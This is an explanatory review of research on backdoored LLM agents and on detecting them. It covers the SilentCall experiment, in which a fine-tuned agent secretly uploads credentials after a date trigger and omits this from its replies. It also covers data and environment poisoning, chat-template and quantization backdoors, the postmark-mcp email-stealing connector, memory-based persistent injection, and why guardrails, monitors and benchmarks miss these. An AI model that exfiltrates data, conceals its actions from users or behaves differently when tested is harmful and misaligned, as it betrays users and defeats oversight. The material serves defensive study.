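# Detecting compromised AI agents that keep their ordinary task performance intact

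## Why a compromised agent passes its benchmarks

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell, a browser or an email account. It works in a loop: it writes a short piece of reasoning, requests an action and reads the result, repeating these steps until it has something to report. A tool call is a structured request to run a tool, including its arguments. In *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, Yang, Bi and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent whose user wants black size 10 sneakers for under $170. The agent searches a store, reads the listings and picks the best pair. Its reasoning and action at each step depend on the user's request and on all earlier reasoning, actions and results, so anything it reads along the way can change what it does next.

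Developers and users mostly judge agents by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a known way of scoring success. The score measures utility, or how well the agent does its ordinary work. An attacker can compromise an agent without changing its utility by tampering with its weights (the numerical parameters that training sets), its training data, its tools, its memory or the system that serves it. The attacker usually does this with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the agent carry out a harmful behaviour (the payload) when a chosen condition (the trigger) holds, and behave normally otherwise.

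In the shopping example, the trigger can be a word in the user's request or a brand name in the search results. The agent then buys that brand whether or not it is the best choice. Yang and colleagues also describe a less noticeable version, in which the agent searches through a service the attacker picked but recommends exactly the same shoes as a clean agent would. That agent gets full marks if it is graded by its final answer.

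### One policy, two branches

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, treat an agent as a policy π, a rule that maps whatever the agent currently observes, o, to a probability distribution over its possible actions. A backdoored policy has two branches. Write H for the harmful policy and N for the normal one:

π(o) = H(o) if o contains the trigger, and π(o) = N(o) if it does not.

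N is the policy of a well-trained clean agent, so ordinary use turns up nothing odd. Two rates describe how well the switch between the branches works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered cases in which the payload occurs, and the leak rate is the share of untriggered cases in which it occurs anyway. An attacker wants an attack success rate near 100% and a leak rate near zero.

Suppose a share q of a benchmark's tasks contain the trigger. If the agent's success rate is U on untriggered tasks and V on triggered ones, its expected score is (1 − q) × U + q × V. The score stays close to U when q is tiny or zero. It also stays at U when the agent completes the user's task as well as usual while doing the harm, because V then equals U. In that case, the score would be the same even if every task contained the trigger.

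### How little a clean score rules out

If a trigger occurs in one task in 10,000, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the same work will contain it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 9.5%. The other 90% or so of such benchmarks never trigger the harmful behavior. Even when the trigger does appear, a tester who looks only at the average score is unlikely to notice. An agent that succeeds on 88% of ordinary tasks and fails every triggered one loses less than 0.01 percentage points in expected score, while the sampling error of a 1,000-task benchmark at that success rate is about one percentage point.

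Under the statistical rule of three, if n independent tests produce no failures, then with 95% confidence the failure rate is below about 3/n. The largest failure rate p that would still produce a clean run one time in twenty satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, p is about 3/n. A thousand clean tasks are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, thirty times the rate in the example. For an agent that handles 100,000 tasks a day, 0.3% is 300 harmful actions a day. Many agent benchmarks have far fewer than 1,000 tasks. Boisvert and colleagues tested their agents on two widely used suites, with 115 retail tasks from τ-Bench and 165 web tasks from WebArena-Lite. No failures on those tasks would bound the failure rate only below 2.6% and 1.8%, respectively. By the same rule, a tester would need about 30,000 random tasks for a 95% chance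 of meeting a one-in-10,000 trigger at least once.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* pairs it with two questions about any study that reports no harm from a drug: how thorough were its methods for detecting harm, and how many patients did it follow and for how long? For agents, the question about thoroughness is the more troublesome one. A grader that checks only final answers would record zero failures for the shopping agent with the attacker's search service, however large n was, even if the payload ran on every task.

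Larger samples help, but they have to be very large. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes around 10 million runs. Testing on this scale can be worthwhile for ordinary mistakes, because models that all exceeded 99.9% accuracy on simple arithmetic problems still differed by up to 2.4 times in how often they failed. Kim and colleagues also cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156 by steering the sampling towards inputs that had already produced failures. This works because ordinary mistakes cluster. For one model, 82% of the errors on one problem template involved the fraction 2/7. When a backdoor has a sharp trigger, such a search has no failures to start from, and a round without any failure leaves the sampling unchanged.

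*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to reduce the amount of testing needed. The method estimates the probability that each test query produces the bad behaviour, then extrapolates from how the largest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries. The forecasts cover up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested. But if no test query comes near a trigger, there would presumably be no trend to extrapolate.

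In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) try to test models on something close to real use by having an unreleased model write the next reply in conversations from past ChatGPT traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations and set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of traffic. They note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. (The chance is again 9.5%, since the ratio is the same.) They add that their estimates hold only for the kind of traffic they sampled.

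The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent draws from the conditions the agent will meet in use. This assumption matters more than the sample size, because an attacker chooses the trigger to violate it. Suppose the trigger is a calendar year. Until that year arrives, no task contains the trigger, and 10 million clean tests would bound the failure rate below 3 in 10 million. From 1 January, every task contains it, and the bound no longer applies.

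Test conditions also differ from real use in ways a model can detect. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as evaluations or real traffic. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of conventional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of production transcripts, relying largely on format cues such as exam-style questions. In principle, any such difference could trigger the compromised behaviour.

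### The SilentCall experiment

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built an agent with a calendar trigger and measured its benchmark performance. In their scenario, an attacker publishes an open-weight model in a public repository, where anyone can download it. Users choose it for its benchmark scores. They may review its first tool calls, but the results are consistently correct, so they switch to automatic approval and read the agent's summaries instead.

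The agent does its work correctly until the date in its system message, the standing text that precedes the user's request, reaches 2026. From then on it makes the tool call that the user needs and, alongside it, another call that uploads the user's credentials to outside storage. (The storage address in the experiment does not exist.)

The team fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on synthetic software-engineering conversations in which an assistant works through shell commands. Each conversation had a clean and a poisoned version, which differed only in the year and the added call with its result. For each model size, the team trained three poisoned variants and one matched clean model. Two of the poisoned variants went through an extra round of reinforcement learning. The clean model got the same recipe but only the clean versions. This matched model is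 the most useful part of the design because it lets readers separate the effects of the poison from those of fine-tuning itself.

The backdoor tests used 1,000 triggered and 1,000 untriggered requests from conversations held out of training. The table gives the results in percent, with ranges across the three poisoned variants. Tool-call accuracy is the share of untriggered conversations in which the model made the call the user intended.

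| Model | Tool-call accuracy | Attack success | Leak rate | Average of 18 benchmarks | TruthfulQA | BBQ | XSTest | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 57.3 | 0 | 0 | 52.1 | 57.0 | 87.6 | 77.7 | 42.4 |
| 4B matched clean | 87.7 | 0 | 0 | 44.9 | 52.0 | 76.6 | 79.7 | 28.7 |
| 4B poisoned | 88.0–88.7 | 99.6–99.7 | 0–0.3 | 45.5–46.2 | 48.5–49.7 | 75.0–75.2 | 82.7–85.2 | 25.3–26.9 |
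| 8B base | 60.4 | 0 | 0 | 55.5 | 67.0 | 93.2 | 78.3 | 42.2 |
| 8B matched clean | 87.5 | 0 | 0 | 56.0 | 55.3 | 92.3 | 84.0 | 35.4 |
| 8B poisoned | 89.0–89.7 | 99.7–99.9 | 0.3–0.6 | 55.4–56.1 | 55.1–56.4 | 84.6–86.1 | 84.9–86.9 | 33.0–34.2 |

The poisoned models performed ordinary tasks slightly better than their clean counterparts. When triggered, they produced the payload in at least 99.6% of cases. In 95% to 97% of those cases, the malicious call appeared alongside the legitimate one, where a person skimming a log would be least likely to spot it.

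In about 1,000 triggered cases, the fine-tuned models never mentioned the upload in their replies to the user. They learned this omission in fine-tuning, since more than 90% of the untouched base model's replies mentioned the upload when the researchers gave it the same call and result. The fine-tuning didn't need to reward concealment, because the replies in the training conversations described only the legitimate work. By the rule of three, zero mentions in that many cases puts a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the true rate. When the researchers made the models' sampling more random, a few replies did mention the call, but always fewer than 0.4%.

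Pallakonda and colleagues apply the rule to the matched clean models, which produced no payload in 12,000 untriggered trials, and get an upper bound of 0.025%. But those trials were repeated passes over the same 1,000 requests, so the upper bound for new requests is higher than 0.025%.

The 18 benchmarks cover general knowledge, reasoning, coding, commonsense, tool use and safety. At 8 billion parameters, the poisoned models match their base on average. At 4 billion, they score 5.9 to 6.6 points below it, but the matched clean model drops even more, by 7.2 points. Fine-tuning on this data lowers the small model's scores by about that much with or without the poison, so a tester who treated the drop as evidence of tampering would suspect the clean model most.

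According to the paper's summary, the attack "leaves no trace on standard benchmarks". That description fits the average scores better than the individual ones. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the 4B matched clean model scored 11.1% and the poisoned variants scored 29.4% to 34.0%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the clean model scored higher, at 68.0% compared with 60.3% to 61.7% for the poisoned ones. These gaps are not small, but they are hard to interpret because the team trained only one clean model per size, and the poisoned models had twice as many training examples and so about twice as many training steps. A user who downloads a model also has no matched clean version to compare it with, so they could not identify a poisoned model from the published scores alone.

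The team also used four of the 18 benchmarks to test whether poisoning had damaged the models' general alignment: TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods; BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, which measure social bias; and XSTest, which checks for needless refusals of harmless requests. None of them distinguished poisoned models from clean ones. On TruthfulQA, the poisoned 8B models dropped more than ten points from the base model, but the matched clean model dropped just as far. On XSTest, the poisoned models scored higher than the clean ones, whereas damaged alignment should have lowered their scores.

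Only BBQ at 8 billion parameters shows a sizeable gap in the expected direction, up to 7.7 points. The gap nearly disappears at 4 billion. Clean fine-tuning alone lowered the 4B model's BBQ score by 11 points, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch the poisoned 8B model would also have flagged the harmless 4B model.

These benchmarks fail because they average over ordinary inputs, on which the poisoned agent follows the normal branch of its two-branch policy. Such an average would reveal a general loss of honesty or fairness, but it would not be expected to reveal a rule that applies only in 2026. Three methods that examine something other than the quality of the agent's answers did detect SilentCall: an audit of its weights, sampling at high temperature (which makes a model's output more random) and a monitor on its tool calls.

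SilentCall covers one payload, one trigger and two sizes of one model family, so by itself it mainly shows that such an attack is possible. Experiments with other triggers and payloads had similar results. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned a small number of training demonstrations, and the resulting agents leaked confidential user information with over 80% success while maintaining their success on ordinary tasks. According to the evidence review in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), BadAgent, a 2024 attack on agents for operating-system, web-navigation and shopping tasks, succeeded in more than 85% of triggered cases and caused no covert action on clean inputs. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) compares attacks across four agent settings and on both open and closed models, and reports that many preserve high task accuracy while reliably causing harm.

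### The same problem in chips

Chip makers faced this problem well before anyone built language-model agents. Most firms that design chips no longer own a factory, so they send finished layouts to an outside foundry. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dishonest foundry, a single rogue engineer or someone who intercepts the files can then change the circuit. Such a malicious change is called a hardware trojan. Its maker usually designs it to stay dormant until a specific condition occurs, and no software update can remove it once it is in silicon.

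Hardware engineers use the words trigger and payload in the same sense. *MERO*, by Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, describes a trojan that corrupts one signal only when three internal signals take the values 0, 1 and 1 together. If each of those values is rare, the combination is much rarer. Another trojan in the paper contains a counter and acts only after a certain condition has occurred a set number of times, so a test that produces the condition once does not reveal it.

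Every chip is tested after manufacture, but engineers designed those tests to find defects, which occur at random locations. An attacker chooses a location that the tests seldom exercise. Even if a test sets off the trigger, the tester can see the corrupted signal only if it travels through the rest of the circuit to an output. Testers also can't check every possible trojan. Chakraborty and colleagues count about 100 billion distinct possibilities for one small benchmark circuit of 451 gates, even if each trojan has at most four trigger signals and a single payload.

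In simulations of trojans in eight benchmark circuits, conventional test patterns activated an average of 75% of the trojans that used two trigger signals and made 58% visible at an output. With just two more trigger signals, those figures fell to 20% and 13%, so most of the trojans escaped detection.

Because defect tests were not enough, hardware security researchers developed methods aimed at trojans, most of which belong to three families. Golden-reference comparison checks the suspect chip against a chip or design that the defender trusts. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) points out that buyers in a global supply chain often have no such baseline. Side-channel analysis measures physical effects of the chip's operation, such as supply current or signal delay, which extra circuitry can disturb even while the payload is dormant. Rare-activation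 testing repeatedly drives the chip's internal signals to values they rarely take, hoping to hit the combination that the attacker chose as the trigger.

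## Listing what could be compromised and what can be inspected

Every hardware method depends on some form of access, and so does every test for agents. A defender therefore starts by listing the components that someone could have altered, and then lists what they can inspect.

An agent has many components that could be compromised. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists model files, software packages, prompt templates and training datasets. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model), skills (packaged instructions for a particular job), memory entries and workflows. The list should also include the sources of training data and the system that serves the model.

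### Weights, training data and the places data comes from

Developers often build an agent by downloading a public model and fine-tuning it on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent observed and did. Human demonstrations are expensive, so many developers let a stronger "teacher" model work through tasks and train a smaller model on its traces. Boisvert and colleagues tested an attack at each point in this process:

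- In data poisoning, the attacker contributes some of the traces. Each poisoned trace pairs a harmless-looking trigger with a harmful action.
- With a backdoored base model, the attacker publishes weights that already contain the backdoor. The developer then fine-tunes them on clean data.
- In environment poisoning, the attacker controls a web page or tool that the teacher meets while collecting traces. Hidden instructions there make the teacher carry out the harmful action, and the resulting trace enters the training set. The attacker never touches the dataset.

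The payload was always a call that sent the user's details or goal to an outside server. The experiments used customer-service tasks from τ-Bench and web tasks from WebArena-Lite. The table gives results in percent for the two attacks that work through training data.

| Attack | Benchmark and model | Poisoned share of data | Task success before fine-tuning | Task success after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
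| Data poisoning | τ-Bench, Qwen2.5 7B | 5 | 22.6 | 35.4 | 99.7 |
| Data poisoning | WebArena-Lite, Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 0.6 | 17.0 | 100 |
| Environment poisoning | τ-Bench, Qwen2.5 7B | 5 | 22.6 | 43.8 | 100 |
| Environment poisoning | WebArena-Lite, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3 | 0.6 | 16.3 | 91.7 |

A developer who compares the finished agent with the model it was fine-tuned from sees a large improvement. A fairer comparison is with clean fine-tuning, which brought the τ-Bench model to 41.7%, about six points above the version trained with 5% poisoned data. Each score has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so chance could explain the gap.

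For the backdoored base model, the team fine-tuned heavily poisoned models on clean data only. After thousands of clean examples, attack success was still above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena-Lite. The clean web data was the original training set with the poison removed, which is close to the best cleaning set a defender could have.

Reinforcement learning didn't remove the backdoor either. Three passes over 200 clean τ-Bench tasks, with a reward for task completion, raised task success from 35.4% to 45.3% but left attack success at 99.6%. None of those tasks contained the trigger, so there was no harmful behaviour for the training to correct.

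Environment poisoning goes beyond prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads while working, because fine-tuning on the poisoned traces makes the model obey such instructions much more often. The researchers used the same hidden instructions as the trigger when they tested the finished agents. The student models obeyed them in 17% of τ-Bench cases and 41% of WebArena-Lite cases before fine-tuning, and in 100% and 91.7% afterwards.

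### How the defences performed

A developer might screen the traces before training. Boisvert and colleagues ran the data through four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag unsafe content. Each cell below gives the percentage of poisoned samples the guardrail caught, then the percentage of clean samples it wrongly flagged.

| Guardrail | Data poisoning, web | Data poisoning, τ-Bench | Environment poisoning, web | Environment poisoning, τ-Bench |
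|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.9 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.9 |
| AprielGuard | 3.2 / 0.6 | 4.3 / 6.3 | 69.3 / 0 | 9.7 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0 / 0.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5 / 9.3 | 7.8 / 51.8 | 6.6 / 6.0 | 20.8 / 50.3 |

In most test conditions, the guardrail flags poisoned and clean samples at similar rates, so an alarm is weak evidence of poisoning. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean τ-Bench data because customer-service conversations contain many addresses and card details.

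The one real success is AprielGuard on environment-poisoned web data, where the samples contain openly suspicious instructions. It would still leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned samples in place. Boisvert and colleagues consider that more than enough to compromise the model, but the evidence is less clear. In their other web experiment, 225 poisoned samples were the fewest that had any effect and 454 gave 99% attack success, and 380 falls between the two.

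For the backdoored base model, the team tried a detector called Watch the Weights. It works out how fine-tuning changed the weights, reduces the change to a few main directions, and flags tasks on which the model's activations (its internal values while it computes) line up unusually closely with those directions. It flagged every triggered task, but also 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and every harmless web task, so it was useless as it stood. Part of the problem was that the detector needs clean examples to establish what is normal, and for τ-Bench these were mostly general tool-use conversations, so ordinary airline bookings looked abnormal. A defender with clean examples from the actual job might do better.

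Guardrails that monitored the agent as it ran did little to stop the attacks. Two of them, LlamaFirewall and Granite Guardian, left attack success at 100% on τ-Bench and between 85% and 95% on the web tasks.

General-purpose models acting as judges gave erratic results. GPT-5 mini caught every harmful web action with no false alarms, but on τ-Bench it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless cases. The larger GPT-5 caught only 29% of harmful web actions. Boisvert and colleagues attribute the difference between benchmarks to context, since sending data to a server is harmful only if the user didn't want it sent. The instructions also differed, as only the web judge's list of things to look for included data theft.

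### Why a small share of poison is no reassurance

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a few bad examples lose their effect in a large clean dataset, as a developer may assume. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data so that a trigger phrase would make the model produce gibberish.

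The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. If the clean documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, roughly one document in 620,000 was poisoned. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing any poisoned document.

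The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, even when Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. However, they used simple payloads and didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the safety training that normally follows. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

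Pallakonda and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples also matters for an agent's tool calls. They trained the smaller SilentCall model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, even when these made up 49% of the data. On τ-Bench, Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned samples for 97% attack success, while 40 had no effect. The threshold evidently depends on the task, the payload and the model, so a defender can't treat any of these numbers as a safe limit.

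Clean data can help the attacker. In the SilentCall runs where the backdoor took hold, 31 of 36 models had a leak rate of 2% or less when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, compared with 7 of 27 when they did. The clean examples taught the model when to behave normally, which made the backdoor harder to notice.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoned training data that has no effect by itself can take effect once it is diluted with clean data. In the main experiment, the researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary number lists written for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time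 if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. The task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so training can link the hidden trait to either, and it favours the task because the task is the larger feature of the text. Clean examples of the same task without the trait rule that link out, which leaves the name. A simple regression model gives the strength of the learned backdoor as

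L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n)),

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to 0.76.

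A defender who tests a doubtful dataset by fine-tuning a model on it alone may therefore find no backdoor, even though training on the full mixture would produce one. The defender has to test the model trained on all the data.

The effect has limits. Clarke and colleagues worked with small models, and the German answers disappeared when they replaced the clean number lists with general instruction data. Their test with harmful behaviour gave a weaker result. They trained on examples of gaming a grading script, each under a system prompt that asked for it. Under that prompt, 6.7% of answers were misaligned after training on these examples alone, and 15.7% after training on a mix of these and clean examples. The original model gave 4.3% misaligned answers.

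### Repackaged and quantized copies

Many users run a quantized copy of a model rather than the file its developer released. A quantized copy stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Volunteers make most of these copies. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face had over 1.8 million files in GGUF, the most common format for such copies, in April 2026.

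Each GGUF file also contains a chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the text format the model expects. Someone who redistributes the file can change the template so that it inserts hidden instructions whenever a trigger phrase appears. This leaves the weights unchanged, so examining them would not reveal the attack. Across 18 models, the trigger cut accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average, while performance on ordinary inputs did not measurably change. Hugging Face's automated security scans missed all the altered files.

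This may be one of the easier compromises to find. A template is readable text, and Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct ones in all those files. A defender can compare a copy's template with the one the original developer published.

Quantization can activate a hidden backdoor. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) describes an image classifier that behaves normally at full precision, even when the input contains the attacker's trigger. The backdoor becomes active when the user quantizes the model with standard software. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extends this kind of attack to the GGUF format. The attacker here is the model's original publisher, so users are exposed even if they download the official file and convert it themselves. The defender therefore needs to test the exact file that will run.

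### Tools and plug-ins

Agents commonly reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. Developers often install MCP connectors from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. In September 2025, npm carried a connector called postmark-mcp, which let agents send email through the Postmark service. Postmark had no part in it. The first 15 versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16 also worked, but one added line sent a blind copy of every email to a server belonging to the connector's developer.

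Koi, a security company, discovered the theft when its software flagged a change in the package's behaviour at version 1.0.16. Its researchers then read the code and found the line. The agent's work showed no sign of trouble, because the emails went out and the tool reported success each time. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, confirms the version and the method. The package disappeared from npm after Koi contacted the developer, but copies already installed kept forwarding mail.

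The scale is less certain. Koi guessed that 300 organisations were affected, based on 1,500 downloads a week, but Paubox, an email-security vendor, puts the total at 1,643 downloads. Koi also warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), however, this developer uploaded the package on 15 September and the malicious version on 17 September, so if those dates are right, the period of trust lasted only two days.

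Signatures and hashes would not have caught it, because the thief was the publisher. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and a match shows only that the file is the one the publisher released. *Agents of Chaos* makes the general point that such records improve transparency but do not establish that a component behaves safely.

Comparing the new version with the previous one, a simple form of golden-reference comparison, did work. A company that stayed on version 1.0.15 until someone had reviewed the update would have lost nothing. The same kind of impersonation continues. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records a package that imitated an official database connector and sent out the computer's network name as soon as anyone installed it.

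### Stored memory and files

An agent that starts with only clean components can still acquire a backdoor through what it reads and saves. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) introduces ClawTrojan, a benchmark with 339 samples of such attacks and 23 harmless or borderline controls. In one example, each step looks harmless when read alone. First, a project note requires release reports to include a short diagnostic block. A configuration file later defines that block as text copied from a private notes file. When the user asks for a release report, the agent copies the private text into a shared document.

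With GPT-5.4 as the agent, 95.5% of the attack steps succeeded. Attacks from two older benchmarks, which place the malicious instruction in a single context, almost never succeeded against the same model. The 95.5% doesn't show how often an attacker's first attempt would work, because Tan and colleagues checked their samples against GPT-5.4 and repaired those that failed. But 88% of the attack steps also succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which they didn't use to check the samples.

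Existing defences mostly examine the current prompt or the next action, and they left attack success between 74% and 94%. The team's defence, DASGuard, records where each piece of text came from and removes instructions from untrusted sources before the agent saves them. It reduced attack success to 15.8% but raised false alarms on 13% of the 92 harmless steps. Without the record of sources, attack success rose to 92.7%. A defender's inventory should therefore list who wrote each stored instruction as well as which files exist. The team has not yet tested DASGuard against attackers who know how it works.

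Memory also deserves particular attention because a trigger planted there can persist through later steps. In the *BackdoorAgent* experiments with a GPT-based agent, this happened in 78% of attacks on memory, compared with 60% of attacks on tools and 44% of attacks on planning.

### Two companies and what each can inspect

Suppose a company downloads a quantized model from a volunteer's page, fine-tunes it on traces that a teacher model collected from live websites, and gives the fine-tuned model an email connector and a folder for notes. Boisvert, Puri and Drouin imagine a similar firm in *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*. A product manager asks the agent for a counterproposal to a competitor's strategy and receives a good one, but while researching it, the agent read a hidden paragraph on a technology blog and sent the manager's confidential figures to an attacker.

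This company's inventory would include the base weights, the quantized copy with its template, the traces and the websites they came from, the connector, the notes, and the serving system, which the company runs itself. Each entry should record who made the item, its exact version, whether a trusted copy exists, and who could change it after testing.

It can examine nearly everything except the original developer's data and methods. The developer's official release is therefore a good "clean base model" for finding changes that the volunteer made, but a poor one if the developer planted the backdoor. The weight audit that detected SilentCall also requires the suspect model's training recipe. Pallakonda and colleagues expect model-sharing sites, but not ordinary users, to have the means to use it.

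Suppose a second company rents a model through an interface. It sends text and gets back text and tool-call requests, but it can't see the weights, the activations or the template. The provider controls the serving system, which matters because, as Fogel and colleagues note, earlier research showed that someone who controls a deployment can lastingly change a model's behaviour through the system prompt alone. The provider can also replace the model at any time, so a test result applies only to the version running at the time.

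The renting company avoids the volunteer's repackaged file. But it usually chooses its own connectors and keeps its own notes, so it is as exposed as the first company to another postmark-mcp or to the attacks in ClawTrojan. If it runs the tools on its own computers, it can check every call before it takes effect, without access to the model.

The table matches each kind of access to the tests it permits. Pallakonda and colleagues list high-temperature sampling as a test for people who have the weights, but an interface that lets customers set the temperature should allow it too.

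| What the defender can inspect | Tests it permits | Company that downloads | Company that rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Screening for poisoned examples; training a matched clean model, if the recipe is also known | Its own traces only | Only data it supplies for fine-tuning |
| Weights | Comparison with the publisher's file; high-temperature sampling; searches for an unknown trigger | Yes | No |
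| A clean base model | Comparison of weights and behaviour; with the training recipe, the weight audit that detected SilentCall | Yes, for changes made after release | No |
| Activations | Detectors that look for traces of a backdoor in the model's internal values | Yes | No |
| Outputs only | Rare-activation testing through prompts; behavioural fingerprints | Yes | Yes, for the version then running |
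| Tool calls only | Checks on each call before it runs; fingerprints of tool use | Yes | Yes, if it runs the tools itself |

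## Comparing the agent with a trusted reference

The most direct way to find a malicious change is to compare the suspect system with a version known to be clean, called a golden reference. For example, engineers can check a delivery of chips by measuring the power use and timing of a few samples, then taking them apart, photographing the circuitry and comparing the images with the design file sent to the factory. If the samples are clean, their measurements become the reference for the rest of the delivery.

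Du, Narasimhan and colleagues point out in *Self-Referencing* (2010) that sampling works poorly if the attacker alters only some of the chips. If 1% of a delivery carries a trojan and the engineers dissect ten chips, they have a 9.6% chance of opening an infected one. The method also assumes that the design file is clean. A trojan added during design appears in both the file and the chip, so comparing the two won't reveal it.

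### How well imaging finds changed cells

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested the comparison on four real chips from successive manufacturing generations, which engineers label by the size of the smallest structures: 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Each chip consists of standard cells, which are small ready-made blocks that each carry out one logical operation, with filler cells in the gaps.

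Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains that the red team altered the design files because nobody can add a trojan to a finished chip. The team created ten mismatches per chip, at random positions unknown to the blue team. In four places the chip had a logic cell where the altered file showed filler, and in six the chip and the file had different logic cells.

The blue team removed the silicon from the back of each chip, took thousands of electron-microscope images and lined them up with the design file. To find added cells, its software looked for vias, small vertical connections that logic cells have and filler cells lack. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with another one on the same chip that had the same label in the file.

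| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells examined | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. It also flagged 517 unchanged cells, 161 of them because of dust or debris. This false-alarm rate of about 0.015% leaves few enough cells for a person to check by eye.

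All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Puschner and colleagues expected better images and better software to help. Dorschel and colleagues later reanalysed the same images, and their matching method found every change in the original experiment. But they also found that five pairs of cells with different functions in the 28 nm library have identical via patterns, a problem that sharper images alone may not solve. In most of these pairs, the two cells compute opposite results, such as a buffer, which passes its input on, and an inverter, which flips it.

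To show why this matters, the researchers altered the layout of a small 28 nm processor but did not manufacture it. Swapping two cells for lookalikes made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, and images like those in the study would not reveal the swaps. Designers can prevent this with almost no overhead by leaving the lookalike cells out of the chip.

### Comparing regions of one chip

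Engineers can't dissect a chip they want to use, so they measure side channels such as supply current. Clean chips of the same design draw different amounts of current because of process variation, the natural physical differences between them. A small trojan adds so little current that this variation can hide it.

Du and colleagues get around this by comparing regions of the same chip. Test inputs activate one region at a time, and for each pair of regions the engineer computes

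S = (I₁ − I₂) / I₁,

where I₁ and I₂ are the currents the two regions draw. Suppose that on a clean chip the adder draws 10 milliamps and the subtractor draws 8, so S is 0.20. On another clean chip, every transistor happens to draw 20% more. The currents are then 12 and 9.6, but S is still 0.20. A trojan that adds 0.4 milliamps to the first chip's subtractor lowers S to 0.16. The total current would not have revealed it, because the two clean chips already differ by 3.6 milliamps.

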